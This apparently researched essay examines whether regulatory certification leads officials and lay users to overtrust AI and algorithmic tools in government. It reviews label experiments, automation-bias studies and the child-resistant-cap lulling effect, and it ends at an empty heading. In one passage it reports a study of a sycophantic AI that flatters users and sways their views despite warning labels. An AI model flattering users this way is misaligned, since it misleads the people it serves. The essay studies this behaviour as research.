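# Does regulatory certification cause overtrust in AI systems used by governments?

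## What certification and overtrust mean, and how one could cause the other

Governments use software to help decide which defendants wait for trial in jail, which benefit claims to investigate and whether a face in a crowd belongs to someone the police want. Some of these systems use machine learning, but many are simple scoring rules that add up points for things like age and past arrests. In many of these uses, an official must review the software's output or make the final decision. This arrangement is called "human in the loop", and policymakers count on the official to catch the software's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend some form of human oversight.

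Governments also test these systems, approve them and sometimes certify them. This should keep bad tools out of use, but an official who knows that a regulator has approved a tool may see little point in checking it. The auditors, ministers and courts that oversee the official may think the same. It is hard to establish whether this happens, because automation, heavy caseloads and fear of blame can all produce the same careless review even when a tool has no certificate.

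### The terms

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body, or by the maker itself where the law allows, that a system meets a set of requirements. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "conformity assessment" for the procedure behind that statement, in which somebody shows that the product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Official endorsement is any weaker public sign of approval from an authority, such as a validation study, an order to use the tool, a watchdog's clearance or a court ruling in its favour. Much of the evidence from government concerns endorsements, and the officials who use these systems may not care about the difference.

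The case for certifying AI starts from the fact that a system's maker knows more about its quality than the buyer, who often has no good way to find out. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, points out that finance, healthcare and food safety have the same problem, and that certification there turns a complex technical evaluation into a signal outsiders can understand. People who see the signal can then skip some checking. Certification is therefore partly meant to let officials check a tool less, so the worry has to be that they cut back too far.

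Trust is a person's belief or feeling that a system is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows, changes or rejects the system's output. Changing or rejecting the output is called an override. Trust can change without reliance changing, and vice versa. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, raises the possibility in its subtitle that verification is irrelevant to users' stated trust but decisive for how they invest.

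Police in London use live facial recognition software that compares passing faces with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. Green cites research by Fussey and Murray in which officers judged the matches correct at three times the actual rate. If 20% of matches had been right, for example, officers would have accepted 60%. This is overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its performance in that use warrants. Over-reliance is the corresponding error in behaviour, such as stopping someone on a wrong match that the officer could have caught. It is measured by the share of wrong outputs that reviewers follow. Calibration, which is how closely people's reliance on a system corresponds to how often it is right, was poor in this case.

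Officers could make that mistake without having heard of a certificate. One likely cause is automation bias, which psychologists have repeatedly found in the laboratory. It leads to two kinds of error that Green distinguishes. In commission errors, a person follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it, and in omission errors, a person fails to act because no alert came. Worries about certificates mostly concern commission errors, but a certified fraud detector could also lead to omission errors if an investigator approves every unflagged claim without checking it.

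### When relying more is the right response

If officials follow a tool more often after it is certified, that alone does not show overtrust, because the extra trust may be warranted. In the advice-taking model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general readiness to accept AI advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

In a hypothetical example, a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Each output concerns a yes-or-no decision, so a reviewer who rejects a correct output or follows a wrong one makes the wrong decision. If the tool has no certificate, the reviewer follows 80% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. If the same tool is certified, the reviewer follows 95% of the correct outputs and 60% of the wrong ones.

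| | No certificate | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right outputs rejected (of 900) | 180 | 45 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 100) | 40 | 60 |
| Final errors | 220 | 105 |

The certificate cuts final errors by more than half. But the reviewer also misses 20 more of the machine's mistakes, and catching those is the one job the law intends the reviewer to do. Whether the certificate looks harmful or successful therefore depends on whether someone measures only over-reliance or only accuracy.

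A reviewer who followed every output without checking it would make 100 errors, fewer than in either column. Checking adds more errors than it prevents here because the tool is right nine times in ten and the reviewer discards so many good outputs. This is plausible, since Green reviews experiments in which people mostly chose badly when they departed from an algorithm's advice.

Counting all errors as equal also ignores how much harm each one does. If a reviewer rejects a correct fraud flag, the treasury loses some money, but if the reviewer accepts a wrong one, a family may lose its income. In the table, the certificate prevents 135 rejections of correct outputs and adds 20 acceptances of wrong ones. It therefore does more harm than good if accepting a wrong output is more than 6.75 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

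Even with equal weights, the certificate's benefit depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let *w* be the share of wrong outputs. The reviewer's error rate is 0.20(1 − *w*) + 0.40*w* without the certificate and 0.05(1 − *w*) + 0.60*w* with it. The two rates are equal when 0.15(1 − *w*) = 0.20*w*, or *w* = 3/7 (about 43%), and the certificate raises total errors when *w* is higher than that.

Because fraud is rare, more than 43% of a tool's fraud flags can be wrong even when the tool looks good on paper, although few agencies would knowingly buy a tool that is wrong that often. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a tool flags 80 of those 100 along with 5% of the 9,900 honest claims. It raises 575 flags, of which 495, or 86%, are wrong. If the same reviewer checks these flags, the certificate increases final errors from 214 to 301. Yet a certifier could truthfully report that the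 tool classifies 95% of claims correctly. An investigator who takes that figure to describe the flags is badly mistaken, since only 14% of them are right. With this tool, more than 43% of flags are wrong whenever fewer than about 8% of claims are fraudulent.

### Four pathways to weaker checking

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what it does. They argue that the person can reduce risk only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, counts oversight as effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes"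 (EDPS, 2025). A certificate doesn't change the reviewer's formal power, but it could weaken checking by affecting the reviewer's beliefs, vigilance or fear of blame, or by shielding the system from the bodies above.

The simplest of these pathways is through belief. A certificate is evidence about a tool's accuracy, and how much it should change a reviewer's estimate depends on how strict the certifier is. Suppose half the tools on the market are good, with 5% of outputs wrong, and half are poor, with 30% wrong. The certifier passes 90% of the good tools and 30% of the poor ones. Three in four certified tools are then good, and a certified tool has an expected error rate of about 11%, compared with 17.5% for a tool picked at random. A reviewer who sees the certificate should therefore expect about 11% of outputs to be wrong. One who takes it as proof that the tool is good will expect only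 5%, and so overtrust the tool. If the certifier passed every tool, the certificate would carry no information, and the reviewer should still expect 17.5%.

Drawing on research on persuasion, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) suggests that a label may serve as a quick cue that lets users judge a system without much thought, or may prompt them to think harder about the system's trade-offs. The earlier studies it cites reached different conclusions about whether labels raise trust at all.

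Lower vigilance is different because the reviewer may look less closely without changing their opinion of the tool. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of automation bias as the use of an automated result in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for cues that something has gone wrong, and warns that people with too little attention, motivation or training may miss those cues. A certificate could plausibly reduce their motivation, because looking for faults can feel like a waste of time when experts have already examined the system.

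Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can help tell these two pathways apart. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains that the theory separates sensitivity (*d′*), a person's ability to distinguish signal from noise, from the criterion (*c*), the amount of evidence the person requires before deciding. For a reviewer, sensitivity is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and a lower criterion means the reviewer accepts outputs more readily. Roughly, a change of belief should shift the criterion, and a loss of vigilance should reduce sensitivity.

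In the 1,000-output example, the certificate moves *c* from about −0.3 to −0.9, while *d′* rises slightly, from 1.1 to 1.4. The reviewer follows outputs more readily but is no worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. If the certificate had instead led the reviewer to follow 90% of right outputs and 80% of wrong ones, *d′* would have dropped to about 0.4, which is close to not checking. Final errors would still have fallen, from 220 to 170, so a study that counted only final errors would record an improvement and miss the sharp decline in checking.

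Fear of blame can make officials over-rely on an algorithm without overtrusting it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an official who suffers personally when they reject an algorithm's advice and turn out to be wrong. In one example, a judge uses a risk assessment tool, which is a scoring rule or model that estimates how likely a person is to offend, miss court or be harmed. The judge incurs a loss *c*ᴵ by jailing someone who would not have offended or missed court, and a loss *c*ᴵᴵ by releasing someone who goes on to do either. To minimize expected loss, the judge should release a defendant whenever the probability of a bad outcome is at most *c*ᴵ/(*c*ᴵ + *c*ᴵᴵ).

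McLaughlin and Spiess then add a penalty, Δ, which the judge suffers only after releasing someone against the tool's advice and seeing it go badly. When the tool advises against release, the threshold for release therefore falls to *c*ᴵ/(*c*ᴵ + *c*ᴵᴵ + Δ). If the two costs are 1 and 3, the judge releases defendants with a risk of up to 25% without the penalty, but only up to about 17% with a penalty of 2. A defendant whom the judge puts at 20%, having already allowed for what the tool's advice reveals, should be released but is jailed because of the penalty.

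The model does not include certification, but it would be easy to add. Overruling a state-certified tool is harder to defend afterwards than overruling an uncertified one, so certification would probably raise Δ. Teaching the judge in the model about the tool's limits would not help, because the judge's beliefs are already accurate. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that the judge has nothing to overrule.

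Shielding happens above the level of the front-line reviewer, who need not even know that the certificate exists. Green argues that rules requiring human review give policymakers and the public a false sense of security about flawed algorithms, and then shift the blame for any harm from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. When the public raised concerns, it also described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that needs human review. Green is writing about human oversight, but a certificate could have the same effects. An agency could cite it in response to complaints, and an auditor or court could take it as a reason not to examine the system itself. Certifiers could also assume that reviewers will catch any remaining errors, while reviewers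 assume that certifiers already have.

People can also overtrust a system by reading too much into an accurate certificate. Every test covers particular conditions. A face-matching system that does well on passport photographs may do badly on blurred street video, and a risk score that works in one county may fail in another. The tool may be excellent at what the certifier tested, but people overtrust it when they extend that result to a use that nobody tested. People similarly read too much into the standard for medicine bottles when they call the caps childproof. The US Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 requires packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open. *Chasing red herrings*, a study of such packaging, quotes the statute as adding that this "does not mean packaging which all such children cannot open".

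### The lulling effect

Those caps gave rise to an older form of the hypothesis. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. In 1984 the economist W. Kip Viscusi published a paper on what he called the lulling effect. He found that the caps had made no significant difference to the rate of aspirin poisoning among children. Painkiller poisonings among children under five rose from 1.1 per 1,000 in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Growing sales accounted for some of the rise, but 47% of it came from an upward shift, beginning in 1972, that Viscusi could not otherwise explain. He concluded that the regulation had led to 3,500 additional poisonings a year. *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a Wichita Liberty blog post that reprints this conclusion, wrongly describes the poisonings as deaths.

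Viscusi's explanation was that parents had come to rely on the caps and grown careless with medicines in general, including those without a safety cap. This is a form of risk compensation, the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions, as the injury prevention specialist James Hedlund put it. Risk compensation can be sensible, since parents have less reason to worry about where they keep a bottle if it really is harder to open. Viscusi thought it possible but unlikely that fully rational choices could produce an effect as large as the one he found. His claim that the caps lulled parents therefore involves a misjudgement of risk, just as overtrust involves a misjudgement and not only a rise in trust.

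Viscusi inferred the carelessness from poisoning statistics, and the unexplained shift that begins in 1972 could have other causes. A year later, in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he conceded that he could not separate the regulation's precise contribution from other shifts in behaviour. Part of his account also has little to do with trust, since parents who left the caps off may have done so simply because the caps were a nuisance.

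Other assessments of the caps are much more favourable. *Chasing red herrings* reports that staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission credit the packaging law and its regulations with saving more than 900 children's lives, and that a systematic review associated the packaging with lower child mortality. These findings are strong evidence against the idea that the policy did net harm, but weaker evidence against lulling, because a safety device can make people careless and still save lives. Child-resistant cigarette lighters seem to have done both. When the manufacturer BIC placed test lighters in 200 American homes in 1990, parents' concern about lighter safety fell by more than a third. Yet injuries to young children fell steeply after the mechanism became compulsory in 1994.

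The comparison with AI is imperfect because a cap physically changes the bottle, so it offers some protection even to the child of a careless parent. Unless the maker improved the software in order to pass, a certificate affects decisions only through how people respond to it, and any benefit has to come from steering them towards better tools or a better level of reliance.

### What would count as evidence

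To show that an official approval caused overtrust in a particular case, an investigator needs to answer four questions:

1. Was there a certificate or another official endorsement?
2. Did the reviewers know of it?
3. Did their behaviour change because of it?
4. Did they follow more wrong outputs as a result?

Causation is usually the hardest part to establish. An agency may introduce a tool, an order to use it and a heavier caseload at once, and comparing decisions before and after can't separate their effects. The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in which two groups see the same outputs and only one is told about the certificate. Even then, participants who face no audit or press criticism may behave differently from a judge who faces both.

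Wrong outputs are hard to count for another reason. A judge who jails a defendant because of a high risk score never learns whether that person would have come back to court, so the mistakes that matter most to the defendant leave no record. When nobody can count these mistakes, a rise in reliance could mean that officials now trust the tool too much or that they trusted it too little before.

When the concern is shielding, the same questions apply to the auditor, minister or court. They over-rely if they leave a faulty system running because someone else has approved it.

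## Experiments that put a certificate on an AI system

In several experiments, researchers told some participants that an AI system had a certificate or a regulator's approval, and did not tell others. The participants were members of the public who played job applicants, investors, patients or users of a diagnostic tool. None of the studies tested officials who check a government system at work. The experiments can therefore show whether a certificate changes what lay people believe about an AI system and how they use it, but officials may respond differently.

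### A certificate on a system that makes mistakes

Magdalena Wischnewski, Alisa Scharmann, Annika Ridder and Nicole Krämer ran the most direct test and presented it in 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers. In their online study, 644 people worked with an AI that identifies bacterial infestation. Some participants got a reliable system and others an unreliable one, and each version came with or without a certificate. The figures here come from *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the paper by OwnYourAI, a firm that sells AI consulting, so they deserve some caution.

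Before anyone had used the system, average trust was 3.53 among people who saw a certificate and 3.19 among those who did not. Average vigilance was 3.67 with the certificate and 3.87 without it. These scores are probably on a five-point scale, since Wischnewski's trust questionnaire, which has a section on vigilance, runs from 1 to 5. Both measures are self-reported, and nobody had yet seen an output, so the vigilance score reflects how watchful people felt or meant to be, not how carefully they checked.

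Once people had used the system, its reliability was the strongest predictor of their trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either. The certificate still had an indirect effect through expectation violation, the gap between how well a person expected a system to perform and how well it did. Suppose one user expects an AI to be right 95% of the time because it has a certificate, and another, who saw no certificate, expects 80%. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the gap is 25 points for the first user and 10 for the second. In the experiment, people felt a larger gap when the unreliable system had a certificate, and this reduced their trust. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where Wischnewski and Krämer work, says certifications raise expectations "beyond what the certification can guarantee".

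So the overtrust that a certificate creates may correct itself, or even reverse, but only after people see the system fail. Judges can't see the system's errors about defendants they jail, and a fraud investigator may wait months for an appeal to expose a bad flag. Such officials could remain for years as the participants were at the start, with more trust, less vigilance and no experience to weigh against the certificate.

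### What the reliance measures can reveal

Trust scores cannot show whether people followed wrong advice. To measure this, researchers often have each participant answer alone, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer. Two ratios describe what happens when the person and the AI disagree.

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

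Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always made the best use of the advice would score 1 on both measures. Low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance, because it means that people had the right answer and gave it up. The score is an unusually clear measure of over-reliance, since the person's first answer shows that they could have caught the mistake.

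OwnYourAI reports that the certificate improved relative AI reliance, especially when the system was unreliable. People who saw the certificate were more likely to follow the AI when it was right. The paper presents this as evidence that certificates support appropriate reliance, but it gives no result for relative self-reliance. The finding is therefore ambiguous, because a certificate that made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right, would also raise relative AI reliance.

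In a hypothetical yes-or-no task, a person working alone is right 70% of the time, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. Adding a certificate raises the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer from 50% to 70%, but the person gets no better at telling good advice from bad. Relative AI reliance then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and relative self-reliance falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

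| Per 100 decisions | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person wrong, AI right | 27 | 18 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 7 | 28 |
| Extra mistakes corrected because of the certificate | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Extra right answers abandoned because of the certificate | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Change in right final answers | +4.0 | −2.0 |

With the weaker system, the certificate makes the final decisions worse, yet relative AI reliance alone would show the same improvement in both columns. The participants in the bacteria experiment may have done better, if the certificate encouraged them to take the advice seriously and they then weighed it well. Measuring relative self-reliance would distinguish between these two explanations.

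### Studies in which a label raised trust

Other experiments have tested the labels and seals that show users a system is certified. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 people about three high-stakes uses of AI (medical diagnosis, loan approval and hiring) and three low-stakes ones (music preference, route planning and price comparison). A label significantly increased people's trust and their willingness to use the AI for both kinds of use, and the increase was larger when the stakes were high.

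The label was a real one, the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services in general. To earn it, a provider has to pass an outside audit against 35 criteria: twelve on security, eight on data protection, nine on reliability and six on fair treatment of users. "Reliability" here includes safeguarding the continuity of the service, but a hiring tool could stay online all year and still pick the wrong people. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and found that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about the model's performance were harder to address.

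de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with an invented hiring system called MyJob. Participants imagined applying for a job and rated the system on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust covered its competence, and affective trust its goodwill and integrity. The researchers also asked whether people intended to use systems like it. Their second experiment compared a simple label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The third added low-stakes systems, such as one that recommends songs, and used the longer label.

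| Effect of the label, in points | People | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, simple label | 128 | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Experiment 2, simple label | 232 | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Experiment 2, label with principles | 232 | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Experiment 3, low stakes | 846 | +0.77 | +0.99 | +0.55 |

An effect of two points on a seven-point scale is very large. The researchers recruited participants for the first two experiments through social media and direct messages, and most were young and lived in Germany. The third experiment used a representative British sample, and its effects were much smaller than those in the second. Even so, cognitive trust rose by 0.77 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of this research.

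Part of that increase may come from distrust of the unlabelled system. In the third experiment, everyone read that some AI systems have a label, and people who rated an unlabelled system also read that it "has not received a certification label". The researchers did this so that both groups would know about labels, but telling people that a system lacks one could easily sound like a warning. De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. Certifying some of an agency's tools could therefore lower reliance on the rest, including equally good tools that nobody has submitted for certification.

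These experiments measured whether trust rose, but they could not show whether it was warranted, because MyJob did not exist and had no accuracy for people to overestimate. Still, some of the extra trust has little to do with anything a certifier could know. The label made people more inclined to agree with statements like "MyJob is competent", although they had no information about how well it chose candidates. The affective scale even included the statement that MyJob "cares about my well-being". In the second experiment, adding the names of seven principles to the label raised trust by about another half a point, without telling people how MyJob had performed on any of them.

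### Studies in which a seal made little difference

*In Seal We Trust?* (2024), a pre-registered online experiment by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, had a different result. The seals generally had no effect on trust in the AI, though trust did increase among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

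*Formal verification for robo-advisors*, which Alina Tausch and colleagues published in 2025, tested behaviour as well as trust. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. One group got a robo-advisor called FinBot, with no information about its quality. A second was told that FinBot had a certificate from TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know for its car safety checks. A third was told that FinBot had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that software has a given property for every possible input. Such a proof could guarantee, for example, that FinBot never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. The fourth group got a certified human adviser.

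| | No information | Certificate | Formal verification | Human adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed statistically significantly between the three versions of FinBot. The subtitle's suggestion that verification might be "decisive for investment behavior" is based mainly on the median investments. People favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a median can jump by thousands of euros when a few people choose a different round sum.

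The null result is more informative about trust than about behaviour. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the certificate's effect on trust between a fall of 0.3 points and a rise of 0.1. This rules out an increase as large as the one in the bacteria experiment, if both used the same scale. For investment, the range runs from about €5,000 less to about €10,000 more, so a certificate could have raised reliance by as much as a fifth without the study detecting it. Even a rise that large would not have shown over-reliance, because the task had no wrong output to catch and no correct amount to invest.

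One clear effect was that people felt they understood FinBot better when it had better quality assurance. Their average score rose from 2.95 with no information to 3.30 with formal verification. Yet they had learned very little about how FinBot chooses investments, and most people don't know what formal verification is. A reviewer who overestimates how well they understand a system might ask fewer questions about it, though Tausch and colleagues didn't test that.

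### Regulatory approval and medical AI

Most labels in these experiments came from bodies with no legal power over the product. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues tested the effect of approval by a regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a medical facility, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI would give an initial diagnosis.

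The method, conjoint analysis, measures how much each feature of an option affects people's choices. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one visit from each pair and rated their trust in both diagnoses. The features varied randomly and independently, so visits with FDA approval had, on average, the same mix of other features as visits without it. Any difference in how often people chose the two kinds of visit must therefore come from the approval.

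| Feature | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
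| AI trained on representative data | No information on data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No such certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 |

An effect of 11.1 points means people chose about 55.5% of visits with FDA approval and 44.5% of those without it. Their trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern as their choices.

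FDA approval had about twice the effect of improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to that of a specialist, which added only 5.7 points. Bracic and colleagues emphasise that performance mattered most, and that an AI better than a specialist gained nearly three times as much as FDA approval did. That larger gain is measured against an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would buy. A regulator's approval could therefore outweigh a real difference in accuracy when the choice is between two reasonably good systems.

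This would be a mistake if approval were only a clue to accuracy, since people already knew how the AI compared with doctors. But they may have had better reasons. Approval could make the performance claim more believable, or reassure people about safety, which the claim does not cover. The experiment cannot distinguish between these reasons, so it shows that approval influenced people but not that they trusted the AI too much.

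The clinician's presence mattered more than any single approval. Patients evidently value having a human involved, even though, as Bracic and colleagues point out, clinicians have a limited ability to oversee medical AI. The study reports only the average effect of each feature and does not examine combinations, so it doesn't show whether people care less about having a clinician present when the FDA has approved the system. Such a drop would resemble the overtrust that certification might cause among officials.

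### Why the results disagree

An obvious explanation is that people respond to certificates from some issuers and not others. *In Seal We Trust?* supports this, and so does the smaller effect of local hospital certification in the medical study. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that self-certification had a negligible effect on how trustworthy users thought an AI was. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* (Kleiner, Hartwich and Antons, 2023) found that applicants' views of AI job interviews depended heavily on whether they trusted the label.

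But differences between issuers cannot explain the largest disagreement between the studies' results. Tausch and colleagues tested certification by TÜV, one of the best-known certifiers in Germany, on participants there and found no increase in trust. De Almeida and colleagues attributed their label to an unnamed foundation and found a large increase. People who trust certifiers may also be more trusting in general, in which case trust in the issuer would correlate with trust in the AI even if the seal had no effect.

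The wording of the certificates may be a better explanation. FinBot's certificate came with a statement that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". MyJob's label came with a description of the expert panel that had checked the system against criteria from the European Commission's advisers, and no comparable caveat. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the caveat may not be the cause, but it could plausibly cancel the effect of a certificate. Older research on shopping websites is consistent with this explanation. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which shoppers who saw a seal covering a site's business and security practices also expected better products, which the seal did not cover.

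Evidence is mixed on whether labels affect trust more when the stakes are high. Scharowski and colleagues found larger effects in high-stakes uses. De Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference in a study that had nearly three times as many people and was designed to detect small effects. Their estimates make it unlikely that high stakes changed the label's effect on trust by more than about 0.4 points in either direction. Stakes may also affect which certificates people value. Kahdan and colleagues report that for high-risk uses, people put more faith in a certificate for the AI application than in one for the process that produced it or the company's management system. For low-risk uses, certificates for the management system worked best.

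A certificate might also fail to raise trust when people already trust the system enough. Tausch and colleagues mention this "trust tipping point", an idea from research on website seals, as a possible reason that *In Seal We Trust?* found no effect. This explanation fits their results poorly, because average trust in FinBot without a certificate was 3.16 out of 5, which left plenty of room for an increase.

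Some of the positive results may come from the way researchers presented the certificate. In the Swiss survey, the same people judged AI with and without the label, so they could easily notice it and guess its purpose. The medical study placed approved and unapproved visits side by side. An official usually works with one system for years and may never compare it with an uncertified one. But presentation cannot explain all of the positive results, because in the first two MyJob experiments and the bacteria experiment each person saw only one version, and the certificate still raised trust.

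Seeing a system perform seems to affect trust a great deal. The participants who rated MyJob never watched it make a decision, whereas those in the bacteria experiment used their system, and the certificate's direct effect on trust disappeared. Tausch and colleagues told their participants that after five years the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, although the researchers had explained that market conditions were partly responsible. The outcome was therefore a poor guide to the adviser's quality, but it affected trust far more than a certificate or a mathematical proof did.

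The investment study did not clearly reproduce the extra disappointment that a certificate caused in the bacteria experiment. After a loss, trust in the four advisers fell by somewhat different amounts, but follow-up tests showed no reliable difference between any two of them. The human adviser may have lost the most trust. The two experiments' results may differ because one bad investment period is weaker evidence of a faulty system than a series of wrong identifications.

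Finally, people's answers to a questionnaire can change without their behaviour changing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested the opposite kind of label. In the 2026 study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that tends to flatter users and agree with them, and some of them saw a warning first. The two more explicit warnings lowered trust in the AI's performance by about 0.11 standard deviations and made people slightly less keen to return, but did not change the AI's influence on them. A certificate might likewise raise trust in an AI without increasing its influence.

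Trust is still related to behaviour. In the robo-advisor study, differences in trust explained about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested. But the clearest increases in trust come from experiments that measured only what people said they would do. The exception is the bacteria experiment, which measured both trust and reliance. There, the certificate affected reliance even though its direct effect on trust had disappeared.

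### From lay users to officials

OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises another CHI 2026 paper, based on interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users viewed certification more favourably than the experts did, so professionals may be less swayed by it. Both groups wanted independent certifiers. The lay users preferred yearly checks, while the experts wanted a new check whenever the system changed.

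Most officials who use these systems aren't AI experts, but they know more about the subject of the decision than lay users do. That knowledge should help a judge or benefits investigator spot a wrong output, though they may know no more than a patient does about what a certifier tested. Officials may also fear blame for overruling a certified system, whereas participants risked no reprimand for overruling FinBot or an AI that looks for bacteria. The experiments could therefore underestimate how much a certificate affects official decisions, even if officials are more sceptical than the public about what it means.

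## Automation bias in the laboratory and among civil servants

A certificate may make overreliance worse if officials already follow an algorithm too readily, but it may help if they tend to ignore it. In flight simulators, students and pilots have followed automated aids and made mistakes that checking another instrument would have prevented. Automated advice has mostly had much less influence on civil servants, caseworkers and tax inspectors.

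### A simulated cockpit

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their plane lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

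Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events and give faulty instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The other students had only the map and gauges. The aid missed six of the 100 events, which tested for omission errors, and gave a wrong instruction on another six, which tested for commission errors.

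| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events that it missed, while students without it overlooked 3% of the same events. The aided students also obeyed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Only one student obeyed none of them, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

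Yet the aided group did better overall. Its students averaged 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. But a student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own judgment added almost nothing. On average, they caught fewer than six of the aid's twelve mistakes and got five of its correct prompts wrong.

These students over-relied on the aid without overtrusting it, at least by their own estimates. They thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought the aid failed more often did make fewer errors, but errors of both kinds were also more common among students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the map and gauges. A certificate could encourage the same feeling, even in an official who knows roughly how often the tool is wrong.

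Experience doesn't seem to prevent automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer.

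Skitka and her colleagues also tested ways to reduce these errors in an experiment with 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some heard in training that they must check each one. None of these measures made a significant difference. Training that explained omission and commission errors cut the number of wrong instructions that students obeyed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it had no effect on omission errors.

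Evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found no significant effect from the accountability imposed in the experiment, although pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors. Officials who have to answer for accuracy have a reason to check the tool, but those who expect blame mainly for overruling it, like the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, have a reason to follow it even when it looks wrong.

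### Three Dutch experiments

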